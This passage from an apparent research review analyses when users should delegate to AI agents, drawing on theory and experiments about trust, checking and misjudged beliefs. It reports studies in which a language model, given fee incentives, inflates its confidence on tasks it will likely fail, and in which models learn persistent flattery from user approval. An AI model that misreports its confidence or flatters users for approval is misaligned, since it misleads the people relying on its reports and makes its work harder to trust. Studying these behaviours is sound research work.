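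Arghal and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about its fees will not always report honestly in equilibrium. If the user thought every report was honest, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after a confident report. The agent could then claim high confidence on hard tasks without damaging its reputation.

They also put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail, and the figure was 72 percent in the cases where the theory predicts it should always do so. Here the agent misjudged its principal, which made it more honest than the theory predicts. When the user was certain to accept a confident report, the model put the chance of acceptance at only 68 percent on average.

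On real mathematics questions, the model had to estimate its own chances of being correct. Its average confidence was 10 percentage points higher than its accuracy when the researchers simply asked for an estimate, and 19 points higher when it could earn fees. Among answers with at least 90 percent confidence, the share that was correct fell from 87 to 74 percent when fees were introduced.

An example with invented numbers shows why knowing about this may not help the user. A successful task is worth 10 to her, doing it herself costs 4 and always works, and the AI's fee is 1. She gains from delegating if the AI's chance of success is above 70 percent. That chance is 90 percent for half of her tasks and 40 percent for the rest. An honest agent would let her identify the first half and delegate only those, for an average gain of 1 per task over doing them all herself.

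If the agent also reports high confidence on 56 percent of the hard tasks, it succeeds at only 72 percent of the tasks it reports high confidence on. Delegating them is still barely worthwhile, but her average gain drops to 0.16. Knowing exactly how often the agent exaggerates would not help her, because she would make the same decisions. Investors who know how much an analyst adds to every valuation can subtract it, but she cannot tell the easy tasks from these hard ones because the agent gives the same report for both.

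Across the beliefs that Arghal and colleagues consider, a user who takes the agent's reports at face value loses 68 percent of what she would gain from an honest agent. A user who knows how the agent reports and has correct beliefs about how many agents are honest and able recovers 29 percent of that loss. When all agents are strategic, the trusting user does worse than she would without AI unless at least 64 percent of them are able. If more than 73 percent are able, she also does better than a user who knows how the agent reports but has wrong beliefs about the agents and turns down too many good ones.

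These results support both sides of the dispute over agency theory. A principal with wrong beliefs can lose much more than she stood to gain. But her loss falls from 562 percent of the potential gain when no agents are able to 36 percent when all are, which fits Hanson's view that better agents need not be worse for her. An able agent here can do more tasks well but is no better at deceiving. The experiment does not show that commercial assistants behave this way, because the user was a formula and the AI model was responding to an incentive the researchers had given it.

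### When to delegate and when to check

We can call a user's delegation a mistake only if we know what she should have done given her uncertainty. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, argue that she should weigh three things: how closely the AI's values match hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and its "reach", meaning the options it has that she lacks. They prove that she should be willing to let it make every possible decision only if its values almost perfectly match hers. For a particular kind of decision, delegating can make sense despite a large mismatch, just as people use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay.

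Under Holmström's loss function, a user who puts no limits on the agent has an expected loss equal to the average of its squared bias plus the variance of its errors. Suppose the agent's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. If it makes no errors, her expected loss is 0.08, so she should slightly prefer delegating to deciding alone, where her expected loss is 0.083. If its errors have a variance of 0.01, her expected loss from delegating rises to 0.09 and she should decide alone. If the agent also has access to options that reduce her expected loss by 0.02, she should delegate after all.

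A user who misjudges the agent can follow this rule and still make the wrong choice. If she is certain that the agent's bias is 0, she expects to lose only 0.01 even without the extra options, so she delegates.

Checking an AI's work can make delegation worthwhile, but only for people who are good at checking. In Huang and colleagues' example, suppose that two workers both know how good the AI is, and that doing the task herself would cost each of them 2. The better checker finds 59 percent of the AI's errors when she checks as carefully as is worthwhile for her.

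| Worker | What she does | Success rate | Value to her employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one, without AI | does the task herself | 75% | 6.9 |
| Poor at finding errors | delegates without checking | 65% | 4.9 |
| Good at finding errors | delegates and checks | 80% | 8.6 |

Delegation can therefore produce poor results even when nobody misjudges the AI. The first worker judges it correctly but still gives it more work than her employer would want, because delegating saves her effort. Misjudgment can make this worse. A worker who is only just good enough for checking to be worthwhile will stop checking if she overestimates the AI's success rate by 5 points.

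Huang and colleagues use data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays to illustrate how to estimate their model. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. A difference of two cases could easily be due to chance, and Huang and colleagues do not present it as a test of their theory.

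*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends dividing work in advance into tasks that the user can check. An agent that passes part of its task to another agent should check that part itself before handing over the result. Smaller tasks also give the user separate results to learn from, so errors are less likely to cancel out in a total.

### When the AI has the wrong model

In *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the learner is the AI rather than the person delegating to it, and its data include users' feedback. If the AI cannot tell approval from accuracy, it may flatter a user, receive approval, and treat this as evidence that its answer was good. The flattery then produces the data that justify it, as the instructor's criticism did.

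Instead of Berk–Nash equilibrium, Xu and colleagues use a broader concept that also covers behaviour that never settles. They start with every action the AI could take and repeatedly remove those it could not justify by beliefs learned from the remaining actions, until no more can be removed. Depending on the rewards, flattery either becomes permanent or alternates with honest answers, so the cycles that are unlikely among users may occur in the AI. Experiments with six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, produced patterns that Xu and colleagues consider consistent with the theory.

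Their model shows how users who reward agreeable answers could create a lasting fault in an AI. Users' feedback in the model follows a fixed rule, so it does not show what users believe or whether they learn. Chandra and colleagues made the opposite simplification, in which the user learns but the chatbot follows a fixed rule. Researchers would have to combine the two to predict what happens when users and an AI learn from each other. That combined process might not settle near the truth, because in the joint project that Murooka and Yamamoto studied, two people with nearly correct beliefs drove each other further from it.
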